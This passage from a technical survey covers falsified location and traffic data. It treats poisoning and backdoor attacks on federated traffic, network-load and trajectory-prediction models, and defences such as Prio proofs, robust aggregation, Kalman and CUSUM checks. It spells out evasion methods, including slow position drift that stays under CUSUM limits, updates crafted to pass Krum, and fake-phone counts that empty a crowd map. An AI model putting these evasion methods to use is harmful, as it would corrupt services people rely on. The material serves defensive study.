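Li and colleagues then designed an attack in which the number of marks varies as it does in honest messages, and the detector's F1 score fell to zero. The same technique defeated the alarm for range queries.

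Their second detector only decides whether an attack is under way, without trying to identify anyone. It adds up the estimated counts of all categories that clearly stand out from the noise. Without an attack, this sum should not exceed the number of users. The test takes less than a second and was right in nearly every trial with at least 5 per cent fake users. With 1 per cent, it was often no better than chance. The exception was randomised response at $\varepsilon=0.5$, where the test still worked perfectly with 1 per cent, probably because each false report moves the estimates so far. When each report has such a large effect, an attacker who inflates a few cells can do more damage but is also easier to detect.

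The test detects inflated counts, so it is less suited to catching an attacker who wants a busy place to look empty. On the map with a million phones at $\varepsilon=1$, each crafted report that names another cell lowers the target's estimate by 0.58 people. About 17,200 fake phones, fewer than 2 per cent of the total, could therefore make a cell of 10,000 people look empty. If they spread their reports evenly over the other 99 cells, each of those cells gains only about 275 people, far less than the random error of 5,900. The test also finds no excess in the overall count, because the estimates still add up to the number of phones.

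Once the server detects an attack, it can collect the data again or try to repair the estimates. For repairs under a strong attack, Li and colleagues recommend Norm-Sub and a variant of their own. They warn that Norm-Sub can reduce the estimates for all non-target categories to zero, which agrees with the range-query results. Their variant corrects only the low estimates and then rescales them all in proportion, so it keeps more of the genuinely popular categories.

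*GeoRecover* (July 2025) repairs crowd-density maps by estimating what the malicious users contributed and subtracting it. According to its abstract, a weakness of earlier methods is that they preset the share of malicious users. An error in that share distorts the repaired density. If $\beta$ is the share of fake users, $g$ the genuine density of a cell and $b$ the contribution per fake user, the server observes $(1-\beta)g+\beta b$ and solves for $g$. For example, if a cell truly holds 10 per cent of the people and 5 per cent of users send crafted reports naming it, then with randomised response on 100 cells at $\varepsilon=4$, $b$ is 2.8 and the server observes 24 per cent. Using the correct $\beta$ recovers the true 10 per cent, but assuming 4 per cent gives 13 per cent, and assuming 6 per cent gives 7 per cent.

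At $\varepsilon=1$, where $b$ is 58.6, assuming 4 per cent instead of 5 gives a density of 71 per cent. The repair is therefore as fragile as the original estimate because of leverage. In tests on two real datasets, GeoRecover recovered the density more accurately than earlier methods. It cannot correct the estimate if genuine and malicious data do not differ statistically, as in an input attack that imitates a possible crowd.

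### When the server sees only the sum

Secure aggregation protects reports without adding noise to each one. In one version, the phone splits its report into random shares for two servers run by different organisations. Suppose the servers calculate modulo 1,000, keeping only the last three digits of any sum. A phone travelling at 50 km/h might send 731 to one server and 319 to the other. Each number alone is random, but they add up to 1,050, which reduces to 50. Each server adds up the shares from all phones, and adding the two totals gives the sum of the speeds. Neither server's data reveals any phone's speed unless the servers collude.

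This rules out most of the defences discussed so far, because they need individual reports. The servers can't take a median, rate reporters, compare traces or even filter out impossible speeds. If four cars report 50 km/h and a fifth reports 5,000 km/h, the mean is 1,040 km/h (provided the system can represent numbers that large), and the servers can't tell which car to remove.

A validity proof restores the range filter. Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017, lets a phone prove that its hidden report satisfies a rule. To prove that a speed is between 0 and 127 km/h, the phone writes it as seven binary digits, $x=\sum_{i=0}^{6}2^i b_i$, and sends shares of the digits. A number $b$ is 0 or 1 exactly when $b(b-1)=0$, so the proof has to show that this product is zero for each of the seven digits.

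The servers can easily add shares but not multiply hidden numbers, so the phone does the multiplication. It builds two polynomials, $f$ and $g$, that pass through the seven pairs of factors, and sends shares of a third polynomial, $h$, that should equal their product. The servers check that $f(r)g(r)=h(r)$ at a random point $r$, and that $h$ is zero at the seven places that stand for the products. If the phone cheats, $fg$ and $h$ are different polynomials of degree at most 14, so they can agree at no more than 14 points. When the servers choose $r$ from more than $10^{18}$ possible values, a false proof has less than a 1 in $10^{16}$ chance of passing. The phone mixes in extra random values so that the check reveals nothing else about the speed.

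With this proof, the fifth car can raise the mean to at most 65.4 km/h or lower it to 40. For a crowd map, the phone sends 100 hidden digits, one per cell, and proves that each is 0 or 1 and that they add up to one. A fake device then adds one person to one cell, compared with 58.6 under randomised response at $\varepsilon=1$. The servers can still add noise to the totals before publishing them, and noise of a few people per cell is enough for the same $\varepsilon$. This approach requires more trust in the servers. Prio keeps reports private as long as one server is honest, but guarantees a correct result only if all of them follow the protocol. Prio3, a later version that the Internet Engineering Task Force has worked on as a standard, uses the same approach with more efficient proofs.

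Proving reachability would take more. For two hidden positions $(x_1,y_1)$ and $(x_2,y_2)$, the phone has to show that

$$(v_{\max}\Delta t)^2-(x_2-x_1)^2-(y_2-y_1)^2\ge 0.$$

The phone can prove this with two squares and another set of binary digits. At 130 km/h a car covers at most 2,167 metres in a minute, and the square of that number has 23 binary digits, so each step needs about 25 multiplications, plus some to show that the coordinates are on the map. An hour of reports, one a minute, needs roughly 1,500, which a modern phone can manage. But the formula uses the straight-line distance, so a report that a car crossed a river where there is no bridge could still pass. To rule that out, the phone would have to prove that its two positions are neighbours in a public table of road segments, which is possible but takes more computation.

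It is harder to tie each proof to the phone's earlier reports. A phone could invent a previous position for every report unless it had to use the one it reported last time. The servers could sign a sealed version of each position when they accept it, and the phone would then prove that its next step starts from a signed position. If the phone shows the same sealed position again, the servers can link its reports into one trip, although they still cannot read the positions. To hide the link, the phone must also prove that it holds a valid signature without revealing which one, and the servers need a way to stop it from using one signature for two different journeys. Where a road passes through areas covered by several edge servers, each server has to accept the others' signatures. The servers also need a rule for when a phone may start a new trace, since otherwise it could appear to jump across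 the city by ending one trip and beginning another.

Even a perfect system of this kind checks only how numbers relate to one another. A phone in a parked car can prove that its reported speed of 5 km/h is between 0 and 127, and that each position in an invented slow trip along the street is reachable from the last. Both proofs are valid because the invented numbers satisfy the rules. Secure aggregation also prevents the servers from noticing that forty other hidden traces show the same slow trip, unless the servers limit how many devices one person can register or require evidence from outside the report.

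## Poisoning models trained on mobile data

A false jam on Waze faded within half an hour once the fake cars stopped reporting. But if a false report changes a trained model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, it continues to affect predictions after its sender has left.

How long the effect of poisoning lasts depends on the training procedure. Suppose false data shift a model's speed forecasts by 10 km/h, and each later round of honest training removes a tenth of the remaining error. The shift halves in about seven rounds and falls below 0.1 km/h after 44. If the operator stops training straight after the attack, the shift stays at 10 km/h until somebody retrains the model. Honest training also doesn't correct errors that occur only in situations honest drivers never produce.

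### One round of training at the edge

A round of federated learning has three steps, as Zhang, Fang and colleagues explain in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (2024). The server sends the current model to the participants, which may be phones, cars or base stations. Each participant trains the model a little further on its own data and returns the result. The server then combines the results, usually with a weighted average:

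$$\theta^{t+1}=\theta^t+\sum_k w_k\,\Delta_k^t.$$

Here $\theta^t$ stands for the model's parameters in round $t$, $\Delta_k^t$ for the change that participant $k$ proposes (its update), and $w_k$ for the participant's weight. The weights add up to one.

False data enter in the second step, when a participant trains correctly on false records. The participant's owner may have altered the records, or Sybil devices may have sent them to an honest edge server. A model that predicts a person's next location uses the next position in the trace as its training label, so a false trace supplies both false inputs and false labels.

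An attacker can insert a false update just before the third step by skipping the training and writing $\Delta_k^t$ directly. The server cannot check the update against the device's data, because those data stay on the device. With secure aggregation, it cannot see individual updates either. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of poisoning in federated learning, attacks on updates mainly aim to damage the model's general performance, while attacks on data typically aim to cause an error the attacker has chosen.

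An attacker can also exploit the weights the server gives to each car. If 19 honest cars have 500 samples each and a twentieth car falsely claims to have 9,500, a server that weights by sample count gives that car half the influence. *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026), a defence for models that learn road conditions from car cameras, therefore counts every accepted vehicle equally. This prevents false sample counts from adding influence, but an attacker can still gain influence by registering more vehicles.

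### Poisoned forecasts of network load

Mobile operators forecast the load on each base station to prepare capacity. *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (Zheng and Li, 2022) describes attacks on neural networks that make such forecasts from recent loads and from loads at the same time in earlier periods. The data were records of texts, calls and internet use from 100 randomly chosen cells in Milan and 100 in the province of Trentino. In each area, 20 of the 100 base stations were malicious. The malicious stations did not coordinate, and each had access only to its own data and, when training was federated, the shared model.

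In the central version, the stations upload their records and the server trains the model, so the attack acts on training data. The attacker looks for changes $\delta_x$ and $\delta_y$ to the past loads $x$ and the load to be predicted $y$ that solve

$$\max_{\delta_x,\delta_y}\ \sum\left(f_{\hat\theta}(x)-y\right)^2,\qquad \hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\sum\left(f_\theta(x+\delta_x)-(y+\delta_y)\right)^2.$$

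The server trains on the altered records and obtains the parameters $\hat\theta$. The attacker wants the model $f_{\hat\theta}$ to do badly on genuine records, but no change may exceed 20 per cent of the difference between the station's highest and lowest loads. The attacking station cannot run the server's training, so it trains substitute models on its own records. At each step it leaves out about 80 per cent of its changes, so that the mixture of altered and genuine records resembles a dataset contributed mostly by honest stations. The attack raised the mean squared error by more than half in ten of twelve cases and by 28 and 44 per cent in the other two. It worked about as well when the attacker guessed the wrong type of network.

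In the federated version, the attack changes the model updates that stations send to the server. Each malicious station starts from the reverse of the shared model's last change, so their updates point in a similar direction even though the stations don't communicate. It then adjusts its update to increase the error on its own data and multiplies it, usually by 1,000. Because the server averages ten updates per round, an update multiplied by 1,000 moves the model 100 times as far as the original would if applied without averaging. The error rose by a factor of more than 100 million in every case.

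No operator would use a model that bad for long, and the obvious remedy is to restore an earlier version. The smaller errors that remain after a defence are more dangerous in practice because they could be mistaken for ordinary forecasting errors.

| Training | Milan data | Error, no attack | Error, attack | Error, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | texts | 0.317 | 0.580 | 0.339 |
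| Central | calls | 0.065 | 0.162 | 0.090 |
| Central | internet | 0.108 | 0.368 | 0.137 |
| Federated | texts | 0.374 | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 0.434 |
| Federated | calls | 0.078 | 2.7 × 10⁹ | 0.082 |
| Federated | internet | 0.110 | 3.5 × 10⁷ | 0.116 |

*Mean squared errors from Zheng and Li. The federated defence combines a limit on the size of updates with Multi-Krum, a selection rule explained below.*

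The central defence is a plausibility check for network load. Real load rarely changes much from one time point to the next, so the server adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring values in each sample. It then removes the samples with the largest sums, up to the share of the data that the operator assumes is malicious. This undid most of the damage on the Milan data. On the Trentino call data, where the error was 0.67 without an attack and 1.14 under attack, the check raised it to 1.54. An attacker could also evade the check by adding the same amount to every value in a sample, which leaves the sum unchanged, although this might do little harm to a forecast based on recent changes.

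The federated defence limits the Euclidean length of each update. In each round, the server computes the median length and flags any update that is more than 40 times as long as the median, or that exceeds it by more than 400 times the typical deviation. Zheng and Li chose these very loose limits so that training without any malicious station would pass, which suggests that honest updates can differ greatly in size.

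### Robust rules and honest outliers

A server can also replace the average with a rule that resists outliers. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the proposed changes separately for each parameter. The trimmed mean discards the $\beta$ highest and $\beta$ lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Krum compares whole updates. Given $n$ updates and an assumed $q$ attackers, it scores each update by summing its distances to its $n-q-2$ nearest neighbours, then keeps the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates.

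Without the limit on size, all three approaches failed against Zheng and Li's attack, even though only a fifth of the stations were malicious. The server picked ten stations at random for each round. The chance that at least five of the ten are malicious is about 2.5 per cent in any one round, but the chance that this happens at least once in 100 rounds is 92 per cent. In such a round the median no longer protects the model, and a single update multiplied by 1,000 can ruin it. An operator who publishes a new median every two minutes would recover from one bad draw at the next update.

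Combining the size limit with Multi-Krum brought errors in Milan within 5 to 16 per cent of their level without an attack. For text messages in Trentino, however, adding Multi-Krum to the size limit raised the error from 3.14 to 4.25. Zheng and Li suggest that the robust rules discarded useful information from honest stations.

People's movement habits make this problem hard to avoid. Suppose eight honest cars are training one parameter that describes how much drivers slow down in snow. Six drive in a city where snow is rare and propose changes of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Two drive in the mountains and propose 3.8 and 4.2. The mean is 1.75 and the median is 1.05, so the median barely reflects the only drivers used to snow. A false proposal of 2 would also look more normal than either of theirs.

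When a model has many parameters, a false update can be closer to the honest updates than they are to each other. Suppose honest updates vary independently in each of $D$ parameters, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two honest updates are then typically $\sqrt{2D}\,\sigma\approx1.41\sqrt D\,\sigma$ apart. A false update that lies half a standard deviation from the honest average in every parameter is only about $\sqrt{1.25D}\,\sigma\approx1.12\sqrt D\,\sigma$ from a typical honest one. Krum selects updates by their closeness to others, so it tends to select the false update, even though that update shifts every parameter in a direction the attacker chose. The more the honest users differ, the larger $\sigma$ is and the further the attacker can shift the parameters. The attacker needs to know roughly where the honest average lies, but can estimate this from successive versions of the shared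 model.

Zhang and colleagues returned to the Milan data with an attack that is easier to carry out. They considered it unrealistic for an attacker to take over real base stations, so they added fake ones that had access only to the shared model. Each fake station submitted a model far from the current one, in the direction of a poor base model. When 5 or 10 per cent of the stations were fake, the coordinate-wise median kept the mean absolute error to 0.23 and 0.26 respectively, compared with 0.21 without an attack. At 20 per cent, the mean, median, trimmed mean and Krum all failed, with errors above 100.

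The median's failure is surprising, because 20 per cent is far below its breakdown point. Either small shifts added up over many rounds, or some rounds had a majority of fake stations. The team's own defence removes extreme values for each parameter and gives more weight to values near the mean. It reduced the error only to 72, still over 300 times the normal level.

### False movement in a 5G network

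A 5G network can also predict which base station a phone will use next and for how long, so that it can reserve capacity there. In *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks*, Al Atiiq, Yuan and colleagues (2024) simulated 10,000 subscribers for each of three movement patterns on the layout of an Indian network. The models predicted both station and duration correctly for 75 per cent of events among commuters, 45 per cent among taxi-like users and 38 per cent among users who wandered like street vendors.

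The attacker in this study controls devices, some of which share one identity. In the most effective attack, two devices with the same identity stay in different places and connect in turn, so the network records one subscriber jumping back and forth. With 100 such devices, accuracy for commuters fell from 75 to 40 per cent.

This attack acts on live input after training, and the models' accuracy for honest users stayed the same. Average accuracy fell because the average included many unpredictable false events. If the models got every false event wrong, about 47 per cent of all events would have to be false to produce this drop. A few devices can generate that many by jumping constantly. In the full dataset, 200 jumping devices produced 142,560 data points, compared with 110,811 from the 10,000 commuters.

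The attack therefore mainly distorts the operator's measure of the model's accuracy. Al Atiiq and colleagues fear that an operator would mistake the falling accuracy for a change in people's habits and retrain the model on the contaminated data. The attack would become data poisoning only at that point, and they did not test how much harm the retraining would do.

They also simulated a person carrying many phones along a street, as in Berlin. This barely changed accuracy for commuters and slightly raised it for taxi-like users, because the phones moved more predictably than the real users. Their filter separates false records from honest ones before retraining, using k-means, a standard method for grouping similar data. It worked because the jumping devices stayed at each station for the same length of time, whereas honest users' stays varied. An attacker could vary the stays too, although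 longer stays would mean fewer false events. A reachability check would catch jumps between distant stations but not between neighbouring ones.

### Backdoors made of ordinary driving

In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that the model learns to link a particular pattern, the trigger, with a wrong prediction, and later includes that pattern in live input. The model works almost normally without the trigger, so testing it on clean data is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

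Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, built the first backdoor attack on models that predict where nearby vehicles will go, which self-driving cars use to plan their own paths. The trigger is a slightly altered path of the vehicle closest to the self-driving car, one that a real car could drive. In the training sample, the attacker pairs this path with a false future, such as a turn towards the self-driving car, and bends the road on the map so that the vehicle appears to follow its lane.

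The attack worked on Argoverse, a public collection of driving scenes, when 5 per cent of the training samples were poisoned. Before poisoning, a model called HiVT missed the true path over the next three seconds by an average of 0.66 metres. After poisoning, its average error was 0.75 metres on clean scenes and 3.67 metres when the trigger was present. The attacker did not know the model's design. An attack counted as successful if the error was at least a metre larger than the clean model's. The success rate was 91 per cent when the attacker had access to all the training data, and still 86 per cent with access to half.

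The supplement to *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* reports that smoothing the paths in the training data, a natural defence against odd movement, lowered the attack's success rate only from 91.1 to 88.4 per cent. Smoothing also raised the error of an unpoisoned model from 0.66 to 0.78 metres. If the attack had not altered the road, smoothing would have cut its success rate to 64 per cent. Inspecting the internals of another prediction model did not help to detect the poisoning either, because the poisoned and clean samples did not form separate groups.

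The attacker needs control of whole scenes, including the map. A phone that reports only its own position does not provide that control, but a vehicle in a federated system might. *Active Client Selection in Federated Trajectory Prediction with Uncertainty-Awareness and Heterogeneous Complexity* (2026) describes a system in which each car records the paths of all neighbouring vehicles with cameras and laser scanners, and every training sample includes a map. A malicious car in such a system could invent the movements of other people's cars. The paper does not study attacks, so published attack success rates may not carry over to this setting.

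*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) uses the coordinated movement of several vehicles to trigger a backdoor in systems that turn sensor input directly into driving decisions. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) poisons models that forecast time series, including traffic. It assumes an attacker who can see all the training data but knows nothing about the model, and the poisoned model still forecasts normally on clean data.

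Removing backdoors would still leave models open to evasion through altered live input. A common defence is to train the model on examples of an attack. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2026) found that a traffic model trained this way can do worse than an undefended model against a different attack.

### Targeted errors in recent federated systems

The attacks on federated forecasting of network load ruined every forecast. More recent studies focus more on attacks that change one kind of prediction without affecting most others. Liu and Papadimitratos simulated 100 vehicles, 30 of them malicious, that trained a model to classify road surfaces from camera images. The malicious vehicles left their images unchanged but relabelled them, for example from "severely uneven" to "smooth".

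With plain averaging, one poisoned model classified 50 per cent of severely uneven roads as smooth, compared with 10 per cent without an attack. Its overall accuracy fell only from 75 to 69 per cent. In the road friction test, the attackers relabelled water as dry road, and the share of water images that the model recognised fell from 72 to 45 per cent. Like mobility traces, the camera images differ between vehicles because drivers see different roads in different weather. Liu and Papadimitratos argue that this variation causes general defences to misclassify poisoned updates as honest.

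The FedTrident defence examines only the parameters connected directly to the two outputs that the attack seems to confuse. It sorts the updates into two groups by these parameters and discards the denser group, because attackers with the same aim tend to propose similar changes. Each vehicle has a rating that starts at 0.8, rises by 0.05 after a good update and falls by growing amounts after consecutive bad ones. Three bad updates in a row exclude a new vehicle.

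Excluding an attacker does not remove what the model has already learned from its updates. FedTrident stores the sum of the accepted changes from each vehicle and subtracts that sum if it later excludes the vehicle. This correction is approximate because honest vehicles calculated their later updates from the poisoned model. It also requires the server to see individual updates and link each vehicle's updates across rounds, which secure aggregation would prevent.

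FedTrident restored accuracy to about the level reached without an attack, even when the attackers changed their target during training. However, it assumes that the denser group of updates is malicious, so the server might discard the honest group if attackers made their updates more varied than the honest ones. It also assumes that fewer than half of the vehicles are malicious.

Other recent designs depend on similar assumptions. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes excluding updates that differ strongly from the majority, but acknowledges that this guarantees nothing once the attackers exceed the rule's limit. In *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025), Ma, Yang and Jiao still describe existing federated methods as vulnerable to malicious participants and try to combine robustness with local differential privacy.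 Poisoning also spreads without a central server. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) reports that when vehicles learned directly from one another, false labels spread beyond the poisoned vehicles' immediate neighbours and gradually corrupted the learning.

An attacker can also poison the model meant to detect false movement. Connected vehicles broadcast their position and speed to those nearby, and a trained classifier can label each message as honest or false. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) studied a federated version of this classifier in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*. On each compromised vehicle, the attack takes 10 per cent of the honest training messages and replaces their most informative features with extreme values typical of false messages. The altered messages keep the label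 "honest", so the classifier learns to accept those values.

As the number of compromised vehicles grew, the attack became much more successful, but accuracy on unaltered messages stayed nearly constant, so an operator who watched only accuracy would have seen no problem. The proposed defence looks for messages labelled honest that resemble false ones, relabels the most suspicious and removes some of the rest. It kept the attack's success rate low, but it relies partly on finding near-identical messages, which this attack produces because it writes the same values each time. In the team's analysis, the attacker can choose whether to attack but cannot vary the altered messages in response to the defence. The defence runs on each vehicle before training, so it can protect an honest vehicle that has collected bad data, but an attacker who controls the vehicle's software can switch it off.

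## Checks on a single trace

The simplest check that runs on the aggregator's server, out of the vehicle owner's reach, needs only two positions from one device and the time between them. The server divides the distance between the positions by the greatest distance the device could have covered:

$$E=\frac{d(p_1,p_2)}{v_{\max}\,(t_2-t_1)}.$$

A ratio above 1 breaks the reachability constraint. At a top speed of 50 km/h, a car can cover 833 metres in 60 seconds. A reported jump of 700 metres in that time therefore gives a ratio of 0.84 and passes, even if the car is parked, while a jump of 1,500 metres gives 1.8 and fails.

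In *A Location Validation Technique to Mitigate GPS Spoofing Attacks*, Samaddar and Easwaran (2024) tested this ratio for a rental company that tracks its electric cars. They simulated 380 trips in Singapore with a report every second. The ratio stayed below 1 on every honest trip and rose above 1 as soon as an attack began.

The check would work less well on real roads. The simulation had no other traffic, and the top speed was the road's speed limit, so a real driver doing 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone would score 1.2. Satellite positioning errors also matter when reports come every second. In that zone, the check allows a car to move at most 13.9 metres between reports, and a car at 45 km/h moves 12.5 metres, so an error of 2 metres is enough to raise a false alarm. When reports are a minute apart, the same error hardly matters, but an attacker can report a false position up to 833 metres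 from the last one.

### Speed, position and the road map

A server can also compare the values in a report with one another. Pesé, Tabaddor and colleagues, in *CARdea* (2026), do this for vehicles that broadcast their position $p$, speed and acceleration ten times a second. The receiver estimates each value from the others:

$$\hat p_{t+\Delta t}=p_t+\vec v_t\,\Delta t,\qquad \hat s_t=\frac{|p_{t+\Delta t}-p_t|}{\Delta t},\qquad \hat a_t=\frac{s_{t+\Delta t}-s_t}{\Delta t},$$

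where $\vec v$ is the velocity and $s$ its size. A message fails if an estimate differs from the broadcast value by more than honest driving would explain. The receiver then looks at ten messages together. If nearly all or nearly none of them fail, it decides at once, and otherwise it passes them to a trained classifier. The first stage takes a tenth of a millisecond on a cheap single-board computer.

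These comparisons have two weaknesses. If a car adds the same 200-metre offset to every position it reports, the differences between positions stay correct, so only the jump at the start or end of the attack looks wrong. Pesé and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who changes position, speed and acceleration together can keep all three consistent.

A road map leaves an attacker fewer false positions that would pass as plausible. Samaddar and Easwaran's server stores points one metre apart along every road, matches each report to the nearest point and measures the distance along the road. It accepts movement along one road, between two roads that share a junction, and between a road and a junction in either direction. It treats any other movement as invalid, even a short hop across a river with no bridge. This works when cars report every second. If they report once a minute, an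 honest car may pass several junctions between reports, and the server would have to search for a route.

After an alarm, the server requests that the car authenticate its next ten messages with a secret key. That stops an outsider who alters messages in transit, but not an owner who sends false ones, because the owner's car has the key.

### Comparing each report with a prediction

A fixed limit on speed or distance treats all reports alike. A Kalman filter instead predicts where the device should be and works out how uncertain that prediction is. Wang, Hong and Ban (2022), in *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction*, use a version for vehicles. In its simpler linear form, the prediction step is

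$$x_k=F\hat x_{k-1},\qquad P_k=F\hat P_{k-1}F^{\mathsf T}+Q.$$

Here $\hat x_{k-1}$ is the last estimate of position and velocity, and $F$ moves it forward to the time of the next report. The matrix $P_k$ describes the uncertainty of the prediction, and $Q$ allows for braking, turning and other movement that the filter cannot foresee. When the reported position $z_k$ arrives, the filter computes

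$$r_k=z_k-Hx_k,\qquad S_k=HP_kH^{\mathsf T}+R,\qquad \epsilon_k=r_k^{\mathsf T}S_k^{-1}r_k,$$

where $H$ picks the position out of $x_k$ and $R$ is the usual noise in reported positions. The difference $r_k$ is called the residual, and $\epsilon_k$ is its squared size relative to what honest errors would produce. If those errors follow a bell curve, $\epsilon_k$ follows a chi-squared distribution, and for a position in two dimensions it exceeds 9.21 only 1 per cent of the time.

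Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 3 metres in each direction and the reports have one of 4 metres. The variances sum to 9 + 16 = 25. A report 10 metres from the prediction scores 100/25 = 4 and passes, while one 20 metres away scores 16 and fails. The cut-off is at about 15 metres. If the phone sends no reports for a minute, $P_k$ grows and the cut-off widens automatically.

The operator still has to choose $Q$ and $R$. A filter tuned to calm driving will flag a driver who brakes hard to avoid a child. *Context-Aware Misbehavior Detection Scheme for Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2019) criticises many earlier detectors for using thresholds set in advance even though driving conditions change.

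The filter also needs a continuous trace, which privacy rules may interrupt. In *Misbehavior Detection Using Collective Perception under Privacy Considerations* (2021), each vehicle keeps one filter for every neighbour. When a neighbour changes its identifier, the receiver compares the new messages with all its filters and takes the closest match. The check can then continue, but the receiver has linked two identifiers that the change was meant to keep separate.

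### Slow drift and cumulative tests

After each report, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the reported position. An attacker can exploit this by adding a false offset that grows over time. If the offset grows by 1 metre every second, the device appears 600 metres from its true position after ten minutes.

With the variances above, the filter corrects 9/25, or 36 per cent, of each residual, so its estimate follows the false reports. However large the total offset becomes, the residual levels off at 1/0.36 = 2.8 metres, and every step passes the 15-metre cut-off. This calculation assumes that the server has the car's true speed. If the attacker also supplies the speed, reporting it 1 m/s too high removes the residual.

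The road map still limits the direction of drift. A reported position that drifts sideways soon passes through buildings, while one that drifts forward only moves further along the road. An invented car does not need to drift, because it has no true position and its trace can start on the target street.

The usual reply to drift is a cumulative test, known as CUSUM, which adds up small errors that point the same way. For the residual $r_k$ in one direction, the server computes

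$$g_k=\max(0,\;g_{k-1}+r_k-b)$$

and raises an alarm when $g_k$ reaches a limit $h$. The allowance $b$ lets ordinary errors drain away. With $b=2.5$ metres and $h=25$ metres, a steady residual of 5 metres raises the alarm after 10 reports, and one of 3 metres after 50. The drift of 1 m/s takes about 97 seconds to detect, by which time the car is 97 metres out of place.

If the attacker slows the drift to 0.9 m/s, the residual never exceeds 2.5 metres and doesn't trigger the alarm, but the offset still reaches 540 metres in ten minutes. Random noise would trigger the alarm sooner, but the attacker controls how much noise the reports contain.

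A more sensitive test raises more false alarms. If honest residuals are independent and have a standard deviation of 5 metres, these settings raise a false alarm about once in 940 reports, or every 16 minutes at one report a second. Doubling $h$ cuts that to about once in 39 hours but doubles the delay in detecting a steady error. False alarms would probably be more frequent with real phones, because satellite positioning errors between tall buildings can last for many seconds.

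Wang, Hong and Ban compared several tests on simulated drives through Seattle. One attack shifted positions by a constant 4 metres, about the width of a lane. The other started with an offset of about 1 metre that grew by 7 per cent a second.

| Attack | Test | Share of false positions flagged | Share of flags that were right | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | single-step | 69% | 52% | 0 |
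| Constant offset | cumulative | 86% | 60% | 0 |
| Constant offset | model of normal driving | 95% | 55% | 0 |
| Growing offset | single-step | 49% | 53% | 3 |
| Growing offset | cumulative | 22% | 30% | 14 |
| Growing offset | model of normal driving | 57% | 45% | 4 |

The cumulative test did worst on the kind of attack it is meant to catch, partly because the attacks lasted only 5 to 35 seconds, so a delay of 14 seconds used up most of a typical attack. A ten-minute drift would leave more time, but by then the false positions would also have corrupted the prediction from which the test calculates its errors. Wang, Hong and Ban attribute the poor result to this corruption. On recorded trips by 15 real vehicles, the test flagged only 14 per cent of the positions in the growing attack. Giving the detector position measurements from roadside units, which the attacker could not alter, raised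 the share flagged in the simulated attack to 84 per cent.

*Weather Data Spoofing Attacks on Rain-Adaptive Millimeter-Wave Frequency Selection* (2026) measured how detection delay varies with the size of the falsification. In the attack, false weather reports hide rain from vehicles, which then choose an unsuitable radio frequency. The detector averages the gap between expected and measured signal quality, with a threshold that gives 1 per cent false alarms. It caught 98 per cent of attacks within 1.5 seconds when the hidden rain was falling at 50 mm an hour, but needed 3 seconds to catch 96 per cent at 30 mm an hour. At 10 mm an hour it caught only 19 per cent, though these missed attacks mattered less because hiding light rain did little harm. Small falsifications are more harmful in position drift, where they add up.

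### Learned models of normal movement

Instead of writing down rules for movement, an operator can train a model on past traces and flag those that fit it badly. A Markov model, the simplest kind, learns how often people go from each place to each neighbouring place. It scores a trace through places $c_0,\dots,c_n$ by its average log-probability,

$$L=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\Pr(c_t\mid c_{t-1}).$$

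Suppose that of 1,000 earlier cars at a junction, 700 went straight on, 299 turned right and one turned left. Going straight on adds −0.36 to the sum, and turning left adds −6.9. A driver who lives down the road on the left therefore gets a poor score every evening, while an invented car that follows the busiest route scores better than most real ones. If nobody had turned left before, the probability of a left turn would be zero, and any car that made one would score minus infinity. Programmers therefore give unseen moves a small probability, and its size determines how suspicious the first cars on a new road look.

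An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a trace and then rebuilds it. For example, it might reduce an hour of positions, recorded once a minute, from 120 coordinates to eight numbers. The score is the rebuilding error $\|x-\hat x\|^2$. The network rebuilds common trips accurately because it was trained on them, but it rebuilds a snowplough's or parcel van's round badly, so genuine traces like these can be flagged as false. Compressing to more numbers reduces these false alarms, but a network with enough of them can rebuild false traces accurately too.

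Sequence models predict the next report from many earlier ones and add up the errors. Because they use more history than the Markov model above, they can detect that a car has circled the same block four times, but an honest driver looking for a parking space may do the same. *MistralBSM* (2024) uses a large language model in a related way, to classify short windows of vehicle messages.

The "model of normal driving" in the table is a one-class support vector machine trained only on honest data. It flagged the most false positions in both attacks, but about half of its flags were wrong. A model trained this way can flag honest data that is merely unusual. A classifier also trained on labelled attacks can learn which oddities are harmless, but it needs examples of the attacks and may miss a new kind.

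### Results from vehicle networks

Researchers have produced such examples mainly for connected vehicles, where identifying vehicles that send false data under valid credentials is called misbehaviour detection. *VeReMi* (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018) introduced the first public dataset for this task, made from simulated traffic with five ways of falsifying a position. Checking whether the sender was close enough to be heard caught different attacks from a simple speed check, which is a good reason to combine the two.

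*VeReMi Extension* (2020) added sensor errors and more attacks. It was generated with F2MD, an open-source simulation framework by Kamel, Ansari and colleagues (2020). F2MD first runs basic plausibility checks on each message, such as whether the sender is within a plausible range and whether its speed agrees with its movement. A second stage uses the results to judge the sender, optionally with machine learning, and a third sends reports to a central service. The separate stages make sense because a single failed check is weak evidence. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) likewise uses "detection" only for a pattern of failures over time.

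Detection rates depend heavily on the type of attack. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (Sedar and Kalalas, 2026) compared a sequence model with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The table gives their F1 scores, first with complete messages and then with 20 per cent of values missing at random.

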